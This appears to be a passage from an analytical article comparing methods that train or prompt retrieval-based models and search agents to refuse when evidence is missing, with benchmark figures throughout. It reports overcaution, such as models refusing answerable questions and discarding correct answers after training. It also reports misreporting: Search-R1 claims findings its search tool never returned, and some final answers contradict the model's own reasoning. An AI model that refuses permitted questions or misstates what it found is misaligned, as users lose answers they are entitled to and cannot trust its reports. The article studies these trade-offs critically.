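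1. Collect about 10,000 questions from three public sets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and ELI5 (requests for a long explanation).
2. Retrieve 100 documents for each question, and find five that cover the reference answer as well as all 100 do.
3. Combine relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways to make about 70,000 question-and-document pairs. The unanswerable ones contain documents that resemble the supporting ones but don't help.
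4. Create the preferred response. For an answerable question, GPT-4 joins the claims of the reference answer into a text with citations. For an unanswerable one, the preferred response is a standard refusal.
5. Collect bad responses from a version of Llama 2 7B, which made mistakes on about 41,000 of the pairs. Keep the worst half, which leaves about 19,000 examples.

Those mistakes included 13,067 answers to questions the model should have refused and 8,786 refusals of questions it should have answered. The rest were incomplete answers or poor citations, and many responses had several faults. Trust-Align can therefore train models to avoid both refusal errors at once.

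DeCLaRe Lab's conference presentation of the work, *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, gives an example of when a model should refuse. The question is where Barack Obama was born, and the documents give his date of birth, his mother's age and his later move to Indonesia, but not his birthplace. A model that answers "Hawaii" is right, but Trust-Align would train it to refuse.

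### The Trust-Score

Song and colleagues measure the result with a score of their own:

Trust-Score = (refusal score + correctness score + citation score) ÷ 3

Each part is built from F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are low if either is low.

- The *refusal score* averages two F1 scores, one for refusing the unanswerable questions and one for answering the answerable ones.
- The *correctness score* starts from the share of reference claims in the documents that the response also states. Its recall averages this share over all answerable questions. Its precision divides the same total by the number of questions the model answered.
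- The *citation score* combines whether the cited documents support each statement with whether each citation is needed.

The Trust-Score follows the evidence standard because it gives no credit for a correct claim that isn't in the documents. Song and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications, models are expected to use their memory as well as the documents.

The precision part of the correctness score falls whenever the model answers an unanswerable question, so a model can raise its score just by refusing more. On QAMPARI, Llama 3 8B scored 35.4 for correctness with Trust-Align and 13.5 with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite. But the published figures imply that the model stated about 31% of the available claims with Trust-Align and 30% with FRONT, so almost all of the gain came from refusing unanswerable questions.

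### What Trust-Align did to correct answers

Trust-Align achieved the best Trust-Score in 26 of 27 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3 8B, it beat FRONT by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5.

Comparing one model before and after training shows the drawback more clearly. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B was given a prompt with two worked examples. The Trust-Scores in this table come from the paper, and the other rates are calculated from its published scores.

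| Question set | False refusals | Missed refusals | Available claims stated | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 2.6% → 28.5% | 82.5% → 37.9% | 72% → 53% | 62.9 → 68.3 |
| QAMPARI | 14.9% → 38.0% | 44.3% → 19.6% | 42% → 31% | 44.0 → 51.4 |
| ELI5 | 1.9% → 57.0% | 78.7% → 15.3% | 71% → 25% | 36.5 → 45.0 |

After training, the Trust-Score rose on all three datasets, but the model stated about a quarter fewer of the available claims on two of them and about two-thirds fewer on ELI5. It also refused more than half of the ELI5 questions that it should have answered.

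The ELI5 figures depend on a doubtful way of labelling questions as answerable. Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Each ELI5 reference has only three claims, and a document could explain the subject well without supporting any of them. This test labels 793 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions unanswerable, so the documents may have contained a good explanation in some cases where a refusal counts as proper.

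Training can also make an overcautious model answer more. Before Trust-Align training, Llama 3 8B answered only 1.5% of the ASQA questions. After it, with the same kind of prompt, the model answered 56.4%. When Song and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model answered every question and stated about 72% of the available claims, compared with 51% when the training included refusals. That difference is the most direct estimate of how much learning to refuse reduced the share of available claims this model stated.

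Most of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, but GPT-4o seems to have lost correct answers too. DeCLaRe Lab reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on part of the data raised its Trust-Score by 6.2 points on ASQA, 23.3 on QAMPARI and 7.4 on ELI5. But on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the training did not cover, the share of questions it answered fell from 66% to 37%, and the share of available claims it stated fell from 66% to 31%.

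### Rewards that software can check

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prepared pairs with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, software scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Nobody has to write example responses, but scoring still requires reference answers and a label for whether each question is answerable.

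Training has two stages. The first uses 300 answerable questions and rewards correct statements with proper citations. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward for choosing correctly between answering and refusing. Leaving aside the points for correct formatting, a response with one statement earns these rewards in the second stage:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
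|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | About 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct answer, badly cited | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct answer, properly cited | 1.5 | 0 |

A wrong answer to an answerable question earns more than a refusal, which discourages the model from giving up on hard passages.

The penalty for bad citations also affects refusals. Suppose a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, gets 70% of the answerable ones right, and properly cites half of those correct answers. If it answers everything, it averages 0.85 per answerable question, less than the 1 it could earn on each unanswerable question by refusing everything. Without the penalty, a badly cited correct answer earns 1 instead of 0.5, which raises the average to about 1.03 and makes answering everything the better policy.

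When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty, Qwen3-8B started to answer nearly every question. Its refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0 to 22.8, which is what a model that never refuses would score. The smaller Qwen3-4B barely changed, but it was already answering at least 98% of the questions with the penalty in place.

### What each stage changed

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on ExpertQA when it reasons before answering. The share of available claims is again calculated from the published scores.

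| Training | Questions answered | Available claims stated | Refusal score | Citation score | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 73% | 43.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| First stage only | 99.4% | 76% | 25.9 | 50.8 | 37.8 |
| Second stage only | 80.8% | 69% | 45.6 | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| Both stages | 52.7% | 53% | 60.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |

The first stage trained the model only on answerable questions. It improved the citations and, consistent with the incentive argument, nearly eliminated refusals. The second stage alone had little effect on refusals. Only the two stages together made the model much more selective, but they also reduced the share of available claims it stated from 73% to 53%. Despite this loss, the paper's correctness score fell only from 40.3 to 39.6, because the model also answered fewer unanswerable questions.

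Across three models and the three main question sets, training with both stages gave a Trust-Score 6.8% higher on average than training with the second stage alone. Sim and colleagues think that learning to answer, cite and refuse all at once gives the model too noisy a signal.

The method failed badly with some models that answer without reasoning first. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 1–4% of the questions in the three main sets to answering all of them, even though the second stage rewarded refusals. A likely reason is that the first stage had taught it never to refuse. The second stage can reward a refusal only if at least one of the model's eight responses to a question is a refusal.

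The reward could also reduce correct answers without causing refusals. Sim and colleagues applied it to models that had already learned from Trust-Align's examples. The correctness score of one of these models, a version of Qwen3-8B, fell from 56.6 to 44.0 on QAMPARI, where a good answer is often a long list. They suggest that strict rewards may teach a model to give only the one or two answers it is most sure of. Exact matching may also explain some of the drop.

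Sometimes the final response contradicted the model's reasoning. For example, one model was asked who had scored the most goals in world football. Its reasoning correctly drew Josef Bican, with 805 goals, from the documents, but its final response was that it couldn't find an answer. Adding a reward for consistency made the reasoning and response agree 8% more often, but lowered the Trust-Score by 1.2% on average.

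### GRACE

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs each question through five retrieval methods, ranging from word-matching search to random selection, to get training passages of varying relevance. For each method, it randomly splits the questions into two halves. In one half, it makes the evidence sufficient by adding any missing supporting passage in place of the lowest-ranked one. In the other, it makes the evidence insufficient by replacing every supporting passage with a distracting one.

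A model trained this way can't succeed just by checking whether the passages are on the right subject, which is the shortcut Abdumalikov and colleagues' model had learned. Zhao and colleagues also tried a cruder version, which paired questions with only supporting passages or only distracting ones. The resulting model recognised 59.8% of the HotpotQA cases with insufficient evidence, compared with 66.2% for the full method. The sentences it quoted as evidence also matched the correct ones much less closely.

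GRACE gives its reward in steps, and a response has to pass each step before it can earn the next part:

| Response | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes evidence, then answers | 1.5, plus a bonus for the right quotation and answer | 0.5 |
| States that the evidence is insufficient | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two decisions carry equal rewards, and the bonus makes a model that can't decide between them more likely to answer. After stating that the evidence is insufficient, the model may still offer an answer from memory, which isn't rewarded whether it is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this abstention, but it is often closer to an answer labelled as unsupported than to a refusal. They don't report how often such answers are right, so the results don't show how useful these answers would be to someone who just wants the answer.

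Here is what the training did to Qwen3-4B. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers.

| Question set | Answerable: exact match | Answerable: judged correct | Unanswerable: properly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER (1,200 answerable, 251 unanswerable) | 0% → 27.08% | 78.83% → 74.25% | 42.23% → 74.90% |
| HotpotQA (296 answerable, 204 unanswerable) | 17.57% → 65.20% | 89.53% → 91.55% | 60.78% → 66.18% |

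Zhao and colleagues highlight GRACE's rise from 17.57% to 65.20% on HotpotQA, but most of it comes from a change in how the answers are worded. A model judge had already accepted 89.53% of the untrained model's 296 answers, and it accepted only 6 more with GRACE. On QASPER, GRACE made a real improvement by correctly flagging 82 more unanswerable questions, but it also answered 55 fewer answerable questions correctly.

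The same training moved Llama 3.1 8B, which was very cautious at first, in the opposite direction on HotpotQA. The share of answerable questions it answered correctly rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, while the share of unanswerable questions it properly flagged fell from 89.2% to 44.6%. Evidently, a balanced reward doesn't lead every model to the same trade-off between answering and refusing.

### Both failures in one comparison

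Zhao and colleagues also tested other methods on the same HotpotQA questions, and their results show both failures that the incentive argument predicts.

| Model and method | Answerable: judged correct | Unanswerable: properly refused or flagged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 89.53% | 60.78% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with Trust-Align | 11.49% | 96.57% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with ARENA | 90.54% | 38.73% | 69.4% |
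| Qwen3-4B with GRACE | 91.55% | 66.18% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-chat, ordinary prompt | 68.92% | 75.98% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-chat with SuRe | 84.12% | 0.98% | 50.2% |

ARENA is a reinforcement-learning method whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence. It slightly improved Qwen's answers but made the model much less likely to refuse when it should. A released 8-billion-parameter ARENA model refused none of the 204 unanswerable questions.

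Trust-Align had the opposite effect, with 96.57% proper refusals and hardly any correct answers. Zhao and colleagues say it made the model too cautious, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Trust-Align's training data penalise unnecessary refusals and its models did much better on their own benchmark. In this comparison, Trust-Align was tested on question sets it wasn't trained on and with prompts that its rivals had adapted. On QASPER, the same model properly refused only 61% of the unanswerable questions.

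A prompt can have as drastic an effect as training. The prompting method SuRe summarises the passages in support of each candidate answer, so it assumes that one candidate is right. With SuRe, DeepSeek-chat answered 45 more questions correctly, but it properly refused only 2 of the 204 unanswerable questions, down from 155.

GRACE has the best overall result in the table, but it leads untrained Qwen by only 3.4 points on 500 questions, from a single training run. The labels are also imperfect, because Zhao and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if the search missed a passage that annotators had marked as evidence, even if another passage contained the same fact. Training needs more detailed labels, because the reward compares the model's quotation with the sentences that annotators marked. A company would have to produce such labels before it could train a model on its own documents.

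The comparison includes models that learned to run their own searches, and Zhao and colleagues count a request for another search as a refusal. Search-R1 made that request for only 47.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this low rate to rewards that depend only on the final result, since a model can then receive the full reward for a correct answer even after misjudging the evidence.

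## Search agents and tools that report a failed search

Search-R1 is a *search agent*, a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to do next. If a search returns five useless passages, the agent can try a different query, unlike a model that sees the results of only one search. It can also refuse, copy an answer from the passages anyway, or answer from memory. Each extra search may find the answer, but may also return a page that only seems to contain it.

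An agent can also use its memory to decide what to search for. If it vaguely recalls that Tami Lynn sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it can search for her name to confirm it. Chandradevan and colleagues removed the evidence from their index and filtered out leftover passages that contained the answer. The filter removed at least one passage in 27–36% of the Claude models' searches but only 18–24% of the Qwen models', because Claude often searched for the answer it already suspected.

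### A search tool that can refuse

Chandradevan and colleagues also tested what agents do when a failed search returns a short message instead of irrelevant passages. They ran the same 557 questions (257 from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA) with the full index and again with the evidence removed. The agents could search up to eight times and were not told in their instructions that the tool might refuse.

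For the questions without evidence, the tool replaced the passages with a code, the sentence "No reliable results were found for this query", and a warning that the index might lack the information. The researchers' software had data on which questions had lost their evidence, so the tool reported every failed search and never raised a false alarm. The table shows how the seven agents' responses to these questions changed when the message replaced the passages.

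| Agent | Natural Questions: refused | wrong | HotpotQA: refused | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% → 90.7% | 79.0% → 7.4% | 12.3% → 97.3% | 84.3% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% → 99.6% | 69.6% → 0.4% | 41.3% → 100% | 55.0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% → 34.2% | 50.6% → 37.4% | 40.7% → 80.3% | 48.7% → 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% → 7.4% | 38.5% → 33.1% | 9.0% → 21.0% | 66.3% → 51.7% |
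| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% → 1.6% | 35.0% → 35.4% | 2.3% → 4.0% | 47.7% → 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% → 2.7% | 52.9% → 46.3% | 2.0% → 4.7% | 49.7% → 47.0% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 0.8% | 94.2% → 92.6% | 0% → 0.7% | 97.0% → 95.0% |

For the first three agents, refusals rose from 24.4% to 83.7% on average, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Their correct answers from memory, already few, fell from 6.8% to 3.9%, so they lost about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones they avoided.

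Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the failed-search message and answered from memory. Sonnet 5.5 first tried more queries, averaging 4.3 searches on Natural Questions instead of 2.2. It also left the user without an answer more often than its refusal rate suggests. With the ordinary tool, about 29% of its Natural Questions runs were classed as "no-answer", which the paper counts as neither wrong nor a refusal.

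The researchers suggest that Search-R1 kept answering because its training never rewarded the answer "unknown". In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after the search tool refused, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had not returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, but the tool had returned nothing about either character.

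The paper reports that the message did not change accuracy on answerable questions, but this was inevitable because the tool never refused on those questions. A real tool has to infer whether its search has failed, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### How the wording changed the response

Chandradevan and colleagues compared five versions of the message. The table shows how often the models refused to answer the questions without evidence, averaged over the two Qwen models and Haiku, and for Haiku alone on Natural Questions.

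| What the tool returned | Three-agent average | Haiku, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| The usual passages, below a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% | 25.3% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 69.6% |

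Removing the passages increased refusals much more than any message did. An empty list with no message raised average refusals by 55 points, while a warning above the usual passages raised them by only about 5. Agents apparently have trouble ignoring text that looks like an answer, even when a warning precedes it.

The over-searching study by Xie and colleagues found a similar result. They added synthetic documents to their collection that indicated when a question had no answer. Proper refusals rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the new documents ranked low or were outnumbered by others that seemed to answer the question.

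The wording mattered more for Haiku. On Natural Questions, adding the advice doubled Haiku's refusals, from 34.2% to 69.6%. Its correct answers from memory fell from 17.1% to 9.3%, but its wrong answers fell much further, from 37.4% to 16.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the main benefit of the advice was fewer wasted searches. On HotpotQA, it searched 4.1 times on average after the explanation alone and 1.7 times when the message also said the model could answer "unknown". Stating in the tool's description that the tool might refuse changed Qwen3-8B's refusals by less than two points.

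### What Claude Opus 5.5 gave up

Opus 5.5 responded more to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Chandradevan and colleagues added one sentence to that prompt, telling the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results contained no supporting evidence. The tool returned its usual passages in this condition.

| Questions without evidence | Refused | Correct from memory | Wrong or hedged |
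|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | |
| Ordinary tool | 0.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Added system-prompt sentence | 21.4% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| Explanatory tool message | 2.7% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Ordinary tool | 2.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| Added system-prompt sentence | 20.0% | 29.0% | 44.0% |
| Explanatory tool message | 4.7% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

On Natural Questions, the added sentence made Opus refuse 54 more of the 257 questions. Opus gave 50 fewer correct answers and only 6 fewer wrong ones. By the evidence standard, all 54 refusals are improvements. For a user who just wants the answer, the change is usually a bad trade, because it breaks even only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 8 times the credit for a correct one. On HotpotQA, Opus gave 37 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is about 2.2.

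Opus would have lost fewer correct answers by refusing at random. With the ordinary tool, 44% of the answers it gave on Natural Questions were correct, so random refusals would have removed slightly more wrong answers than correct ones. The totals may not show every change, since a correct answer could have become wrong while a different wrong answer became a refusal. But a likely explanation is that the sentence makes Opus consider whether an answer has support. An answer Opus recalls from memory has no support in the passages, so Opus withholds it, while a wrong answer copied from an irrelevant passage seems to have some.

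With the sentence, Opus's accuracy on answerable questions went from 54.1% to 54.9% on Natural Questions and from 58.3% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, possibly because it searched more before giving up. On the questions without evidence, its average number of searches rose from 2.3 to 4.0 on Natural Questions and from 3.3 to 5.2 on HotpotQA.

The same sentence worked better with Sonnet 5.5. Over both question sets, it led Sonnet to give 18 fewer correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, the sentence therefore raises Sonnet's score when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.5 points. For Opus, that threshold is about 3.8 points over both sets.

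Chandradevan and colleagues recommend using the system prompt for the 5.5 models, because the tool message hardly made them refuse. For Opus, the message looks better if the aim is correct answers. Across both sets, Opus gave 18 more correct answers and 25 fewer wrong ones with the message than with the ordinary passages. Of these changes, the paper marks only the fall in wrong answers on Natural Questions as statistically significant. Still, the results fit the evidence that irrelevant passages can stop a model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise remember.

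All these counts rely on string matching, which marks an answer as correct only if it contains an accepted form of the reference answer. A check with a model judge found that string matching recognised refusals reliably but marked some correct answers as wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore call their rates of wrong answers upper bounds, and say that the differences between conditions are unaffected. The second claim seems too strong, because if some of the "wrong" answers that disappeared were correct under another name, the message and the added sentence both eliminated more correct answers than the figures show.

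### Detecting a failed search

A real tool needs a detector that decides after each search whether to pass on the passages or refuse. The researchers tried several:

- The cheapest looks only at the pattern of scores in the search results, such as how far the top passage stands out from the rest.
- A *cross-encoder*, a small model that reads the query and a passage together, refuses if even the best passage scores too low.
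- A strict model judge (Qwen3-8B) accepts a passage only if it could support an answer or identify something the search needs along the way. It discards the rest and refuses if none are left.

The researchers set the first two to refuse wrongly on at most 5% of a separate set of answerable questions, and also tried the cross-encoder with a 10% limit. They set no such limit for the judge. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, first on Natural Questions and then on HotpotQA.

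| Detector | Tool refused at least once: no evidence | Tool refused at least once: answerable | Agent refused: no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Strict model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

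(The paper's text gives the judge's false refusals on HotpotQA as 36%, but its table has 34.3%.)

The judge catches the most failures, but it would be a poor choice for a system whose searches usually succeed. If 10 questions in 100 lacked evidence, then at the Natural Questions rates the judge would catch about 6 of those failures and raise false alarms on about 26 of the other 90 questions. The cross-encoder with the 10% limit would catch about 5 failures and raise about 7 false alarms.

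A false alarm doesn't always lose a correct answer. With the judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point on each set, probably because it would have answered many of the affected questions wrongly anyway. Haiku's accuracy fell more, from 54.0% to 45.3% on HotpotQA. The judge refused at least once in 51.7% of Haiku's runs on answerable HotpotQA questions. Haiku searches far more often than Qwen3-8B, and each search is another chance for the detector to make a mistake.

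False refusals posed little risk to Opus 5.5, which mostly ignores refusals. With the judge, its accuracy on answerable Natural Questions items rose from 54.1% to 58.4%, a statistically significant gain, and its accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. The judge presumably helped by discarding irrelevant passages. The models that benefit most from a tool that can refuse are therefore also the most vulnerable to its mistakes.

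### When searching overturns a correct refusal

The questions in Chandradevan and colleagues' index all had answers, which a model might remember. Other questions have no answer anywhere, so refusing is right by both standards and loses no correct answer. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 such questions in *HopRefusalBench* (a different Xie from the one behind the over-searching study). Each takes two to five steps, one of which rests on a false premise, asks for something unknown or leaves out a necessary detail. An invented example is "What is the capital of the country that won the 2030 World Cup?"

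Ten models answered every question once without search and once with up to eight searches of Wikipedia. The models were not told in the prompt that they could refuse. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, and a request for clarification could also count. Searching overturned 20.4–67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without it and corrected 4.2–16.9% of the other responses.

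The two ranges have different bases, which makes searching look more harmful than it was for some models. The published rates imply these counts for four of the ten:

| Model | Correct refusals without search | Lost with search | Gained with search | Correct refusals with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 368 | 75 | 88 | 381 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 253 | 92 | 63 | 224 | 1 |
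| Claude Sonnet 5 | 352 | 151 | 37 | 238 | 207 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 306 | 206 | 44 | 144 | 487 |

Qwen3.5-397B was the only model that made more correct refusals with search than without it. With search, GPT-5.4 lost 92 correct refusals and gained 63, a net fall of 29 across 889 questions. Each model answered each question once with search and once without, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

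A model that no longer refuses correctly may give no answer instead of a wrong one. On 487 questions, Qwen3.6-27B used all eight searches and gave no final response. The share of questions it answered as if nothing were wrong fell from 47.2% to 26.1%. Xie, Sun and colleagues recorded the missing responses as failures and did not ask for a final answer, whereas Chandradevan and colleagues prompted their agents for one after the eighth search. Such a prompt might lead the model to refuse some of these questions and guess at others.

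When the models refused, they gave the right reason between 84.7% and 98.4% of the time, depending on the model. GLM-5.1 refused only 125 times, but 123 of those refusals were correct. Many agents kept searching after they had enough evidence to refuse. Kimi-K2.5 did this most often, in 57.9% of the runs where it had that evidence. The models did best on questions with false premises, which a page can contradict, and worst on questions with missing details. No model properly handled more than 11.6% of the questions with missing details, because a search easily finds an answer for one of the possible meanings.

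### What searching gains

A test with only unanswerable questions can't measure the benefit of searching. The over-searching study has 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other half, it reduced proper refusals by 12.8% in relative terms, which is only 7 percentage points. Search was therefore a net gain if a proper refusal counts the same as a correct answer.

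Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches that o4-mini, an older reasoning model, could make from 0 to 19. Its accuracy jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven, but its proper refusals kept declining as the limit rose. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed the results only slightly, with accuracy rising from 74.1% to 74.6% and proper refusals falling from 46.6% to 45.4%, but nearly tripled the computation per correct response.

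Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model refuses. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to refuse an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. Testing each question in a new conversation would miss this effect.

Prompts recovered more refusals than search had removed. For six models with search, adding examples of proper refusals to the system prompt raised the average refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.6%. At these rates, the examples increase the total of correct answers and proper refusals only if more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. A plain instruction to consider refusing had a smaller average effect, though it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points.

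### News chatbots that stopped declining

Public chatbots gained web search and began to refuse less at around the same time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each audit puts each of ten false claims to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Analysts then classify the response as a debunk, a non-response or a repetition of the false claim. A response that repeats the claim with a caution counts as a repetition.

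In NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time and gave a non-response 31% of the time. A year later, in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), they repeated false claims 35% of the time and always responded. NewsGuard describes a "structural tradeoff" in which the chatbots stopped declining to answer when they gained web search, and then relied on unreliable pages.

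The headline omits that debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. For every 31 non-responses that disappeared, the chatbots gave 14 more debunks and 17 more false claims. On these figures, the newer chatbots are better if the penalty for a false claim is below about 0.8 times the credit for a debunk. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that its broader failure rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%.

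The result also depends heavily on the months compared. The table includes NewsGuard's audits from July 2024 (its first), September 2024, November 2024 and June 2025.

| Audit | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
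| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between July 2024 and July 2025, repeated false claims fell from 30% to 20% and non-responses fell almost to zero. The decline in non-responses is well supported because it appears in almost every successive audit in the table. But the doubling of false claims is not well supported, since it depends on comparing a low month in 2024 with a high one in 2025.

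Several things besides the chatbots changed from month to month. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, so the claims can differ from one audit to the next. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a single difficult one can move the overall rate by up to ten points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's good result may reflect fewer fast-moving stories that month, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections that the chatbots could find.

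The audits also cannot separate the effect of web search from that of a change in policy. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between the two August audits, AI companies added web access and updated their chatbots to decline fewer prompts. Some of the non-responses that disappeared may not have concerned evidence. A chatbot may decline to help someone spread a false claim because the request is harmful, and NewsGuard can still record a non-response. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it cites them to promote its own news chatbot.

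The 2026 results do not show a continuing rise. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. This result is not comparable with those of the regular audits because the test included no requests to spread misinformation and used different scoring rules.

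NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, and the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often. Some of their other failures were hard to classify. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.
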